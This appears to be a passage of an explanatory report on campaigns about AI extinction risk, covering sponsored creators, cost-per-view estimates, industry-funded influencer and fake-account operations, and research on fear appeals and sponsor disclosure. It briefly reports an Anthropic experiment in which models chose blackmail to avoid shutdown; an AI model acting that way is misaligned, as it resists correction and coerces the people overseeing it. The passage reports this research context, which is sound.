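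Many people are unfamiliar with the idea of extinction from AI, as they were with nanotechnology, and Kahan's experiment suggests that their opinions may move further apart as they learn more. The political groups now spending money on AI could also tie the issue to a party, as the Clinton administration and its opponents helped to do with climate change.

Experts disagreed in several of these cases, but the sides were different from those in the AI debate. Official assessments of GM food found no special risk, and campaigners told the public not to rely on those assessments. In the AI debate, the heads of leading companies have signed warnings about their own technology, while some scientists dismiss the danger. This will confuse viewers who usually decide whom to believe by asking who stands to profit.

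A bigger difference between GM food and AI is that people use AI in their daily lives. British shoppers saw little benefit in GM food, and even less after a few months of bad publicity. Someone who uses a chatbot to help with tax forms every week has her own evidence that AI is useful, so a campaign is less likely to persuade her otherwise. She may still accept that much more powerful systems would be dangerous, because using a chatbot for tax forms gives her little evidence about them. Even if frequent users are more relaxed about AI, using it may not be the reason, since people who already like technology probably use it most.

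AI is also changing much faster than public debate about the earlier technologies did. Rapid technical progress doesn't necessarily change public opinion. Fiske found that beliefs about nuclear war had stayed remarkably stable for four decades, even as the weapons became far more powerful. But the public saw little of that progress, whereas AI companies release new systems to the public every few months, and some of them misbehave in ways that make the news. People's thoughts of nuclear war faded within weeks of seeing *The Day After*. During a campaign about AI, people will probably be reminded of the subject more often, though many of the reminders will be new products they enjoy using.

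## The reach, cost and funding of online campaigns about AI

*Superintelligent AI*, the home page of the British campaign group ControlAI, puts the danger of extinction from AI on a par with nuclear war and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Very few people are likely to have seen that message on the group's own YouTube channel, whose videos got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. A video that ControlAI paid another creator to make got 1.6 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. An episode it sponsored of SciShow, a science series by the YouTuber Hank Green, got 1.8 million.

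### Creators, a book and one viral post

Other groups pay people who already have an audience. By April 2026 the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects through a digital media scheme, on which it planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they posted was about AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe. Some of the videos that safety groups back only explain how fast AI is improving, so view counts for sponsored videos include views of videos that don't warn about extinction.

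Sponsors also don't control what else a creator says. Green said in a statement that he wanted his viewers to hear a variety of views on AI, and that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

AI Species, Drew Spartz's specialist channel on AI risk, had more than 300,000 subscribers in April 2026. One of his videos covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Spartz said the video performed poorly at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

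Experiments like that one are easy to cite without their context. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026; roughly, "Who is making us anxious about AI?") is a Chinese commentary hostile to campaigners on both sides. It points out that in Anthropic's best-known test two models chose blackmail in 96% of runs, but only after the researchers had removed nearly every other option. When nothing threatened the models and their goals didn't conflict with the company's, none of them chose blackmail.

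The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has reached well beyond the book's readers. Green interviewed one of its authors on his personal channel without a sponsor. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduces Soares as a researcher who kept warning about extinction when most people had moved on to using AI for work, school and birthday parties. Sales figures don't count people who know the argument only from such interviews.

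A post that apparently had no sponsor reached the largest audience. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, accused AI companies on X of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put the post at over 110 million views the next day, and Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, put it at over 150 million the day after. That is about 80 times the figure for the SciShow episode, though a view on X may mean only that the post appeared on a screen.

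The post drew far more attention after the head of Anthropic's alignment science team publicly agreed with it, according to Axios. Huxiu reports that Coxon had edited the text with friends and arranged help with the first round of sharing. Elon Musk called the episode a "psyop" but gave no proof. Coxon said he hadn't expected the post to spread so far, and a campaign would probably find it hard to plan for such a result.

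### "Protect What's Human"

The Future of Life Institute's campaign, "Protect What's Human", reaches people through paid advertising. The first round of money went to Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to Huxiu. Of that, $1.2 million was spent in North Carolina on prime-time local television, streaming services and social media.

Two of the main adverts, "Wisdom" and "Hands", contain almost no technology. They show children on bicycles, a young guitarist, a farmer, a carpenter and young parents, and end with a line about human hands having built America. A viewer could easily end up wanting AI rules without thinking about extinction, so a survey on extinction might show no effect even if the adverts worked as intended.

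The campaign also recruits ordinary people to make videos. People First, the public relations firm that runs this part, asks for construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans. It pays them for each post, however few followers they have, and payment takes 10 to 15 working days.

The $8 million figure is the campaign's maximum budget, not an audited total of what it spent, and there seems to be no independent count of how many people saw the adverts.

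### The price of a minute's attention

The most detailed public attempt to compare costs comes from two people who fund such videos. Austin Chen works at Manifund, a platform that finances charitable projects, and Marcus Abramovitch directs some of its grants. In September 2025 Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed this measure:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × message fidelity × message alignment

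They then divided the result by the cost in dollars. The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. Where creators didn't supply data, Abramovitch assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video.

The other three terms are judgments:

- **Audience quality** is 1 for a person chosen at random from the world's population, and higher for people with more influence, money or relevant talent.
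- **Message fidelity** is how much a minute conveys compared with a minute by Robert Miles, one of the first YouTubers to specialize in AI safety. If three minutes of another video are worth one of his, its fidelity is a third.
- **Message alignment** runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the message matches what the person doing the calculation wants the public to hear.

Costs include the creators' unpaid time at a market wage, minus any income from adverts and sponsors.

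A commenter applied the first part of the formula to *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, in the discussion under *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, a copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The film had 507,000 views, and the commenter assumed that people watched a third of it on average:

507,000 × 27 × ⅓ ÷ $20,000 ≈ 228 viewer-minutes per dollar

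This is about 4 cents per view. But the $20,000 was a prize the film won, and the commenter didn't know whether it covered Shepherd's costs and time. The share of the film that people watched is also a guess. Michaël Trazzi, who makes interviews and short clips about AI safety, said people watch about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his, but only 12% of his most viewed podcasts. If people watched 12% of the film, it would get 82 viewer-minutes per dollar.

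The quality weights can change the result even more. Abramovitch gave the audience of Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, a weight of 4, and he gave every channel except Miles's a fidelity below 0.5. With an audience weight of 4, a fidelity of 0.5 and a third weight of 1, the film's 228 minutes become 456. With an audience weight of 12, which he gave Miles, they become 1,368.

Chen and Abramovitch estimate that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Promoting an existing video on YouTube buys about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar. A 30-second Super Bowl advert that costs $8 million and reaches 120 million viewers also buys about 8, or 24 if American viewers are given triple weight.

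At the Super Bowl's price of about 7 cents per viewer, the $1.2 million for North Carolina would buy enough airtime to show each of the state's 11 million residents a 30-second advert once or twice. In the 2020 election, Acronym showed each person it targeted an average of 754 adverts, with hardly any effect on turnout.

### Which channels came out on top

After the quality adjustment, AI Species and the interview podcast Cognitive Revolution, which earns money from sponsors, were among the best performers. Rational Animations came eighth, and the debate show Doom Debates came third from bottom. Michael Dickens, another commenter, used the same data to rank ten channels by views per dollar. He also published average views and minutes, from which the last column of this table can be calculated. None of the figures includes quality weights.

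| Channel | Views per dollar | Minutes watched per dollar (average channel = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 0.1 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 2.5 |
| AI Species | 35 | 2.5 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.2 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.7 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 1.0 |
| Robert Miles AI Safety | 7 | 0.2 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's longer videos) | 7 | 0.4 |
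| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.2 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.1 |

Trazzi's TikTok clips rank first by views per dollar but roughly last by minutes watched per dollar. Rational Animations ranks low on both measures because it has spent $4.4 million, which Abramovitch said was more than all the others combined.

Some of the data were badly wrong. Trazzi said people had watched his TikTok clips for about ten times as long as Abramovitch had estimated, which would raise the clips' result from 18 viewer-minutes per dollar to 160, or about average. He also noticed that the figure for the Future of Life Institute's podcast included 17 million views of the institute's whole channel, although the podcast had about 1 million.

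Miles thought the estimate of his cost-effectiveness was 12 to 15 times too low. Abramovitch had put Miles's costs at $1 million, but Miles had received about $300,000 in grants. The estimate also left out his popular videos for Computerphile, a channel about computing. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include years of unpaid work. Even at $1 million, the estimate would be about four times too low, although counting the Computerphile videos would presumably mean counting that channel's costs too.

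AI in Context belongs to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, and its place in the table depends on one very popular video. The video presented AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and cost $126,000, including $75,000 of staff time. It got 36 views per dollar, which implies about 4.5 million views. Chana Messinger of 80,000 Hours warned readers to expect the next video to do less well. A donor who pays for ten new channels will probably also get a worse average than the ten in the table, because the table leaves out channels that failed and closed.

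### Minutes watched and minds changed

One commenter said that counting viewer-minutes is like counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out rather than the people who avoid malaria. Abramovitch largely agreed. He said he wanted to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to the government, and used minutes as a rough sign of engagement. He doubted that anyone had ever acted because of a video shorter than a minute. Another commenter replied that almost nobody acts because of a 30-minute video either, and that short clips are useful because they lead the platform to recommend more videos on the subject.

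Dickens objected that the first minute someone watches probably matters far more than the hundredth. Abramovitch thought the value of each minute declined only slightly. But when another commenter asked him to choose, he said he might prefer 100 million people watching two minutes to 4 million watching an hour, and was fairly sure he would prefer 5 or 6 million watching an hour to the 100 million. His answers imply that an hour is worth roughly 17 to 25 times as much as two minutes, although it is 30 times as long. That decline is more than slight, and accounting for it would move short videos up his ranking.

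Trazzi wanted to count viewers' actions instead. He cited a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, that urged viewers throughout to email their representatives. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one email per 40 views. He said a collaboration between ControlAI and the much larger Rational Animations led to far fewer emails.

That response was much better than in Chmel and colleagues' experiment, where none of the creators detectably increased participation. But the channel's regular viewers were probably already worried about AI, so the video may have mobilized them without changing anyone's mind.

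The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory estimated that its work in newspapers and magazines had persuaded about 1.8 million people that AI is an existential risk. He applied a "conversion rate" of 22%, taken from the observatory's before-and-after surveys, which had no control group. He based the audience figures mostly on circulation and admitted they might be too high. Many people who buy a newspaper never read a given article in it, so the number persuaded is probably far lower.

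Abramovitch and Trazzi disagreed more sharply about audience quality. Abramovitch had asked roughly 50 people, most of them at two social venues popular with San Francisco's AI crowd, to name YouTubers who cover AI safety. Everyone mentioned Miles, and three said they worked in the field because of him, so Abramovitch gave him the highest audience weight. Trazzi objected that Miles was just the first to make such videos. He also thought the weights for his own work were far too low. Abramovitch gave the TikTok clips a total weight of 0.1, and Trazzi thought it should be 1. On Trazzi's corrected data, the clips get 16 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar with Abramovitch's weight and 160 with Trazzi's.

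Abramovitch defended his weights and said that the one for Miles should perhaps be even higher. But he and Chen had published the spreadsheet so that people could enter their own, and they expected disagreement. Chen said they were more confident in the relative rankings than in the value of one quality-adjusted minute.

The weights make some sense for a donor who wants to recruit AI researchers, but much less for one who wants to change public opinion, because a talented computer science student has one vote, like everyone else. A campaigner who wants to win over voters could set the audience weight to 1 for every adult citizen and 0 for everyone abroad, but would then need to know which countries the viewers live in.

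The cost of changing one viewer's mind is unknown, because nobody has measured what share of viewers these videos persuade. Each changed mind would have cost about $4 if *Writing Doom* persuaded one in 100 viewers, or about $40 if it persuaded one in 1,000.

### Paid creators on the industry's side

Build American AI is a non-profit affiliated with the super PAC Leading the Future. *The Influence Machine* reports that in April 2026 the marketing agency SM4 offered lifestyle creators on TikTok and Instagram $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI. Build American AI supplied the brief, which included sample scripts about China stealing American jobs. One script ended "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that creators could also bring up data privacy and national security.

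The agency sought creators with left-of-center audiences, especially women who post about family life. Viewers would not have learned who was paying. Taylor Lorenz, who first reported this in WIRED, documented the price, the scripts and the intended audience. It is less clear how many creators accepted or how many people watched. If a $5,000 video got 100,000 views, each view would cost 5 cents, about the same as for *Writing Doom*.

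The identity of the funders is partly disputed. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against big technology companies, lists OpenAI and Palantir among the funders in the title of its press release, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026). Huxiu reports that OpenAI told WIRED it had no organizational relationship with the super PAC Leading the Future and had given it no company money, while Palantir and Perplexity, another AI company, declined to comment. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, are among the super PAC's backers, so the press release seems to count money from people at the top of a company as money from the company.

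Leading the Future says it has raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments, some of it for election adverts. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) reports that Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors, says it has $50 million in cash. The group is spending tens of millions of dollars to persuade voters to accept data centers, which it describes in one post as "job providers". These totals mostly come from the groups themselves, as does the Future of Life Institute's $8 million, but they suggest that the industry's side has considerably more to spend.

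### Following the links

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to share articles about AI. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticizes AI companies, but the article explains its method in enough detail for others to check it.

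The influencers' shortened links pass through an address at mycreator.studio, which records the influencer and the campaign, before opening the article. Philip Dowdell, who carried out the investigation, found over 8,000 posts with such links, most unrelated to AI. At least two dozen campaigns concerned AI, and most of these attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the Trump administration's policy on chips and China, including Nvidia's sales there. Only three of the articles they promoted took a cautious view of AI.

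Dowdell connects the links to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm. Many of the linked pages carry a tag with "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. A creator who had confirmed to WIRED that they had a contract with Urban Legend used links that went through the same address. Under an old version of the firm's terms, creators were to receive fees for "conversions", such as clicks or sign-ups.

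This is strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but payment for any particular post is only a reasonable inference. It is much less certain who commissioned the campaigns. One post disclosed that it was an advert and mentioned Build American AI, and other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to David Sacks. Several campaigns served Nvidia's interests, but that doesn't show Nvidia paid for them. Urban Legend declined to comment, and three websites whose articles the influencers promoted didn't respond.

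Earlier that year, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) reported that more than a dozen conservative influencers had published suspiciously similar posts against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The similar wording was Johnston's only evidence of payment. People in the same political circle often copy each other without being paid, so similar posts are weaker evidence of payment than a tracking code.

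Urban Legend pays by the click or sign-up, so it must know fairly precisely how many people responded to each campaign. It hasn't published those figures, and the number of influencers or posts is a poor substitute for them.

### Fake journalists and fake opponents

In spring 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI advocacy group Encode, got a list of loaded questions from "Michael Chen", a reporter who didn't exist, according to Tom's Hardware. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project found that AI had generated the email and nearly all of the 94 articles on Chen's news site, The Wire by Acutus.

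Johnston also found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used the site. Leading the Future responded that it had not known of the site, that an outside vendor seemed to have used it, and that it had ended the relationship. That may be true, since a group whose vendors hire others in turn can be unaware of what its money pays for.

The newsletter Obsolete reports that in June, Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides of the AI debate, so at least one account was misrepresenting its position. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* describes a wider network of anonymous accounts that posted offensive material and personal attacks. "False-flag" means that the accounts pretended to oppose AI while calling for violence, which would make real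 opponents look dangerous.

The headline goes further than the summary below it, which links the accounts to people connected to Leading the Future. That connection doesn't prove that the super PAC ordered the posts or knew about them. The super PAC's statement about the vendor concerned the fake news site, so it doesn't establish whether the group was involved with these accounts.

Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traces thousands of posts in favor of Nvidia and its chief executive to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. That link alone doesn't show who hired the operation.

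OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a network on the opposite side. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users wrote in Chinese and asked for posts in which supposed Americans criticized data centers. OpenAI can see what its users type, so it has better evidence than outside investigators usually do. But it also needs data centers, so it would benefit if people saw opposition to them as foreign propaganda. Most Americans in one poll opposed a data center in their own community, and a single network of fake accounts is very unlikely to explain that.

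### The offer to Sabine Hossenfelder

Creators who warn about extinction may also be taking money without disclosing it. On 5 September 2026, Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about an offer to promote the message that AI will soon destroy humanity. According to Huxiu, a lobbying organization offered her a high fee but would not reveal who was funding it. The script was already written, including which papers to cite and when to show fear on camera. She could change very little, and she turned the offer down. She also said that other people pay for optimistic videos about AI, and that creators don't disclose most deals of either kind.

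Her account is believable, since Build American AI's agency also sent out ready-made scripts. But she describes only one offer and names neither the organization nor its funder, so nobody else has been able to respond. Nothing in her account suggests the offer came from ControlAI or the Future of Life Institute, both of which talk openly about paying creators. Her claim that most deals stay secret is harder to assess, because a creator sees only the offers she receives. If she published the script and the emails, reporters could look for the same wording in other people's videos.

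## How advocacy messages fail

### When viewers learn who paid

A viewer who learns that somebody paid for a warning has reason to trust it less. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend et al., 2020) pooled experiments on paid posts, product placement and similar material. Disclosure made people more likely to recognize the content as advertising and lowered their opinion of the brand and the source.

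Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, found that a political attack advert from an unknown group worked better than one from a candidate, but the advantage disappeared when participants learned who the group's donors were. Groups on both sides of the AI debate therefore have a reason not to disclose their donors.

In these experiments, people learned about the sponsor around when they saw the message. Someone who reads six months later that a favorite creator took $5,000 for a script also learns that the creator hid it, which may do more damage than the payment. No published experiment seems to have tested disclosure at either time on a video about AI risk. A funder could adapt the design of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, in which some participants learned a chatbot's specific purpose before it tried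 to persuade them, while others got only a general warning or none. Some viewers could learn the funder's name before a video, some after it, and some not at all.

Labels that identify the writer seem to matter less. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 people read policy messages that were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human, or unlabeled. The researchers chose policies on which people had weak opinions, to give the labels the best chance of making a difference, but found no detectable effect on persuasion. However, a label saying that a chatbot wrote a message doesn't identify the person or group promoting it.

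Campaigns that warn about AI have a special reason not to canvass with it, because doing so may put off the people they would most want to recruit. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study of the US and UK, found that people who considered AI riskier reacted worse to campaigns that contacted voters through AI and were more inclined to avoid those campaigns in future.

### Companies that warn about their own products

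AI companies attract suspicion even when everyone knows who is speaking. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its stock market launch in November 2026 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). Critics think such warnings are partly a sales pitch. *AI CEOs are scaring America* (Axios, 2026) explains that a technology that sounds immensely powerful also sounds valuable, and that the danger suggests only a few companies can build it safely.

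When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos cybersecurity tool because it was too powerful for general release, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing". Fast Company Middle East reports that OpenAI soon released its own security tool, also with restricted access. OpenAI may have come to share the concern, or it may have concluded that restricting access worked as marketing.

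A second charge is that the companies want rules that suit them. A large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that would ruin a start-up, so strict regulation might protect it from competition. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) describes a dispute over draft legislation that Anthropic had secretly circulated to US lawmakers. After the draft leaked, Nathan Calvin of Encode asked why anyone should trust Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that its strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a leading company that builds AI responsibly raises the standard for the others.

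The marketing theory doesn't easily explain why a company would frighten its customers. Only 26% of voters viewed AI positively in an NBC News poll cited by Axios, and frightened voters may demand regulation that costs the companies money. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its views on safety could hurt it politically. This is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* provides better evidence. It reports that Amodei was among more than 1,000 AI workers who backed an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. He risked little by signing, but a slowdown would cost his company a lot of money.

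A person can believe in a danger and also profit from talking about it, but a campaign's success depends more on what the audience thinks the speaker's motive is than on the motive itself. In a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, participants read an argument about the courts that supposedly came from either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Similarly, viewers who think warnings about AI hurt sales would probably find Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, more persuasive than viewers who think the warnings raise the share price.

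Distrust of a source may also wear off. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students articles on subjects such as whether anyone could build an atomic submarine. Some students thought the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written the submarine article, and others thought it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. The trusted sources changed far more minds at first. Four weeks later the difference had vanished, apparently because students remembered the claims but no longer connected them with their sources. A video by a distrusted messenger could therefore have more long-term influence than a survey taken right afterwards would suggest.

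AI company leaders seem to persuade only some audiences. Engagious found that liberals considered the chief executives' warnings fairly convincing, though the warnings did not convince conservatives in its July focus groups. Many participants also didn't believe a rival script's optimistic claims that AI would transform health, food production and the economy.

People can also accept a warning without trusting the person who gives it. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) quoted Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads. The warning resonated with many respondents, but a majority didn't trust him to manage the risk. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less likely to support regulating it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that distrust of AI companies may help advocates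 of regulation, as long as they don't rely on those companies to support their case.

Independent experts are a safer choice of messenger. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that Americans' trusted sources on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, although one in five trusted nobody. The institute is itself a non-profit, so it has an interest in this result. People may also say they trust a source without being persuaded by it.

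### Advocates against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, and says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". According to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the center's complaints included Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

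The same center had organized the 2023 statement on extinction, which Anthropic's chief executive signed. People who remember both might conclude that the danger is real and the company reckless, or that the earlier warning was a sales pitch. The list of signers doesn't help them decide, because it includes both Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible and agrees with Soares about very little besides Anthropic.

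Anthropic told Nolan that it still aimed to show that a company could build AI carefully and succeed commercially. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". No survey seems to have measured whether the dispute made the public more or less worried about AI.

Advocates also disagree about what to ask of such companies. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, supports a global pause but objects to campaigns that mainly urge individual companies to stop and raise awareness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that people who quit AI companies and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. Coxon's resignation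 post got attention, and quitting a job is harder to dismiss as marketing than a chief executive's speech, but no one has measured any effect beyond attention.

### Dates that pass or move

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might automate AI research in 2027, leading in one of two endings to human extinction by 2030. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to match human abilities, but their median estimates were somewhat later, so they thought it would probably take longer than the title implied. By the time they added a note about this in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings", millions of people had watched a video about the scenario.

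A couple of months later the forecasters published later dates, and the *Irish Examiner* ran an article headlined "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". It reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. The headline makes the forecast sound like a schedule, and anyone who had taken 2027 as a firm prediction could reasonably feel that the forecasters had been wrong.

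The forecast dates soon moved earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. A campaign that had rewritten its videos after the January headline would have had to rewrite them again within the year.

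Research on weather warnings shows why advocates might worry about this. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the US with a higher rate of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Presumably some people had stopped taking shelter because of earlier false alarms.

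*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants repeatedly decided whether to salt roads against ice. They trusted and followed the advice they received less when it had given many false alarms, but modest differences in the false alarm rate had little effect. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions. For AI, this suggests saying "a one in four chance by 2030" rather than predicting a specific year, even though a probability is less catchy in a video title.

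Residents of a town that gets many tornado warnings and occasionally a tornado can learn how reliable the warnings are, but nobody can learn from experience how often warnings of extinction come true. People can, however, check predictions about AI's abilities. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

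They had overestimated the speed of AI progress, but most people underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that the public and experienced forecasters of world events had underestimated progress the most. A skeptic who stopped listening in January 2026 because the predicted date had slipped would have drawn the wrong conclusion about progress. She could still be right to doubt that AI will cause extinction, since fast progress doesn't prove that AI will kill anyone.

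The forecasters don't seem to have lost access to journalists after revising their dates. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed their next essay, which called for delaying superintelligence to 2040, and noted that Vice President JD Vance had read the first one. Nobody appears to have surveyed readers before and after the dates changed, so it is unknown whether the public trusted the forecasters less.

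### Fear without a remedy

Even people who trust the messenger and believe the forecast may not see what they can do about it. Fear appeals fail in this situation, according to the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte developed in the early 1990s. People first judge how serious a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out.

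When both answers are yes, they try to control the danger. A smoker may quit if he believes that he can and that it would save his lungs. When either answer is no, he tries to control his fear instead, perhaps by turning off the advert or deciding that the doctors exaggerate. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes similar reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953, including aggression towards the person giving the warning.

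The model predicts that video warnings about extinction from AI will work poorly, because viewers can't protect themselves from superintelligence as they could from a disease by getting vaccinated. For a warning to work, they would have to believe both that a treaty or law could stop superintelligence and that their own letters or votes would help bring about such a measure.

But fear appeals have done better in experiments than the model implies. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. They worked better when the message said the recommended action would be effective, but they also worked without that statement. They were more successful with one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than with habits, so they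 may be better at getting people to sign a petition than to campaign for years.

Not all researchers accept such a favorable conclusion. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long-running dispute in which opponents argue that fear appeals provoke defensiveness and work only in rare cases. The two sides disagree partly about which outcomes count. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the frightening message made no difference. Fear may also leave people unsure what to do. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* notes that knowing people are afraid doesn't tell you whether they will sell their shares, check the weather forecast or run.

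The most direct test for AI is a study of 1,200 Americans by Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford. She randomly assigned them to a control group or to read one of three articles on catastrophic risk from AI. One covered only the dangers, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the third covered the dangers first and then the efforts.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Highest after the fearful article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
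| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three; highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between articles could be due to chance |
| Support for a six-month pause | Raised most by the fearful article |
| Intention to read or talk about the risks | Slightly higher than in the control group after the fearful and hopeful articles |

The fearful article raised the share of people who gave existential risk the highest rating from 2% to 9%. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, which reduced its effect. The hopeful article led more readers to think that regulation would work. This belief was associated with support for regulation, as the model would predict, and so was fear.

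The study didn't find a reliable difference between hopeful and fearful messages in winning support for regulation. Johanna used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the texts could explain the results. She also didn't randomize how afraid people felt or how effective they thought regulation would be, so people who already favored regulation may have been readier to believe that it would work. She warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

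Her study also asked mostly about opinions. A person can support an agency because she thinks it would be effective, even if she doubts she could help create it. To act, she has to believe both that the agency would be effective and that she could help. The creators in the 2024 field experiment changed some opinions, but they didn't increase participation or detectably affect people's belief that they could help.

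Viewers probably don't need to understand the technology to believe in a remedy. *Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk* argues from the history of regulation that the public has never understood most of what its governments regulate. Visible harm and credible tools, such as an agency that can enforce its rules, sustained public confidence. By that standard, a video that explains who would inspect AI companies may do more good than another explanation of how neural networks learn.

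### The fear of backfire

Some campaigners worry that warnings could make people less concerned. Much of this worry goes back to a 2010 paper by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, *When Corrections Fail*. They gave people a news article suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, and some people's copies included a correction. Conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe Iraq had had the weapons. The researchers suggested that people might think of so many arguments against an unwelcome fact that they become surer of their original view.

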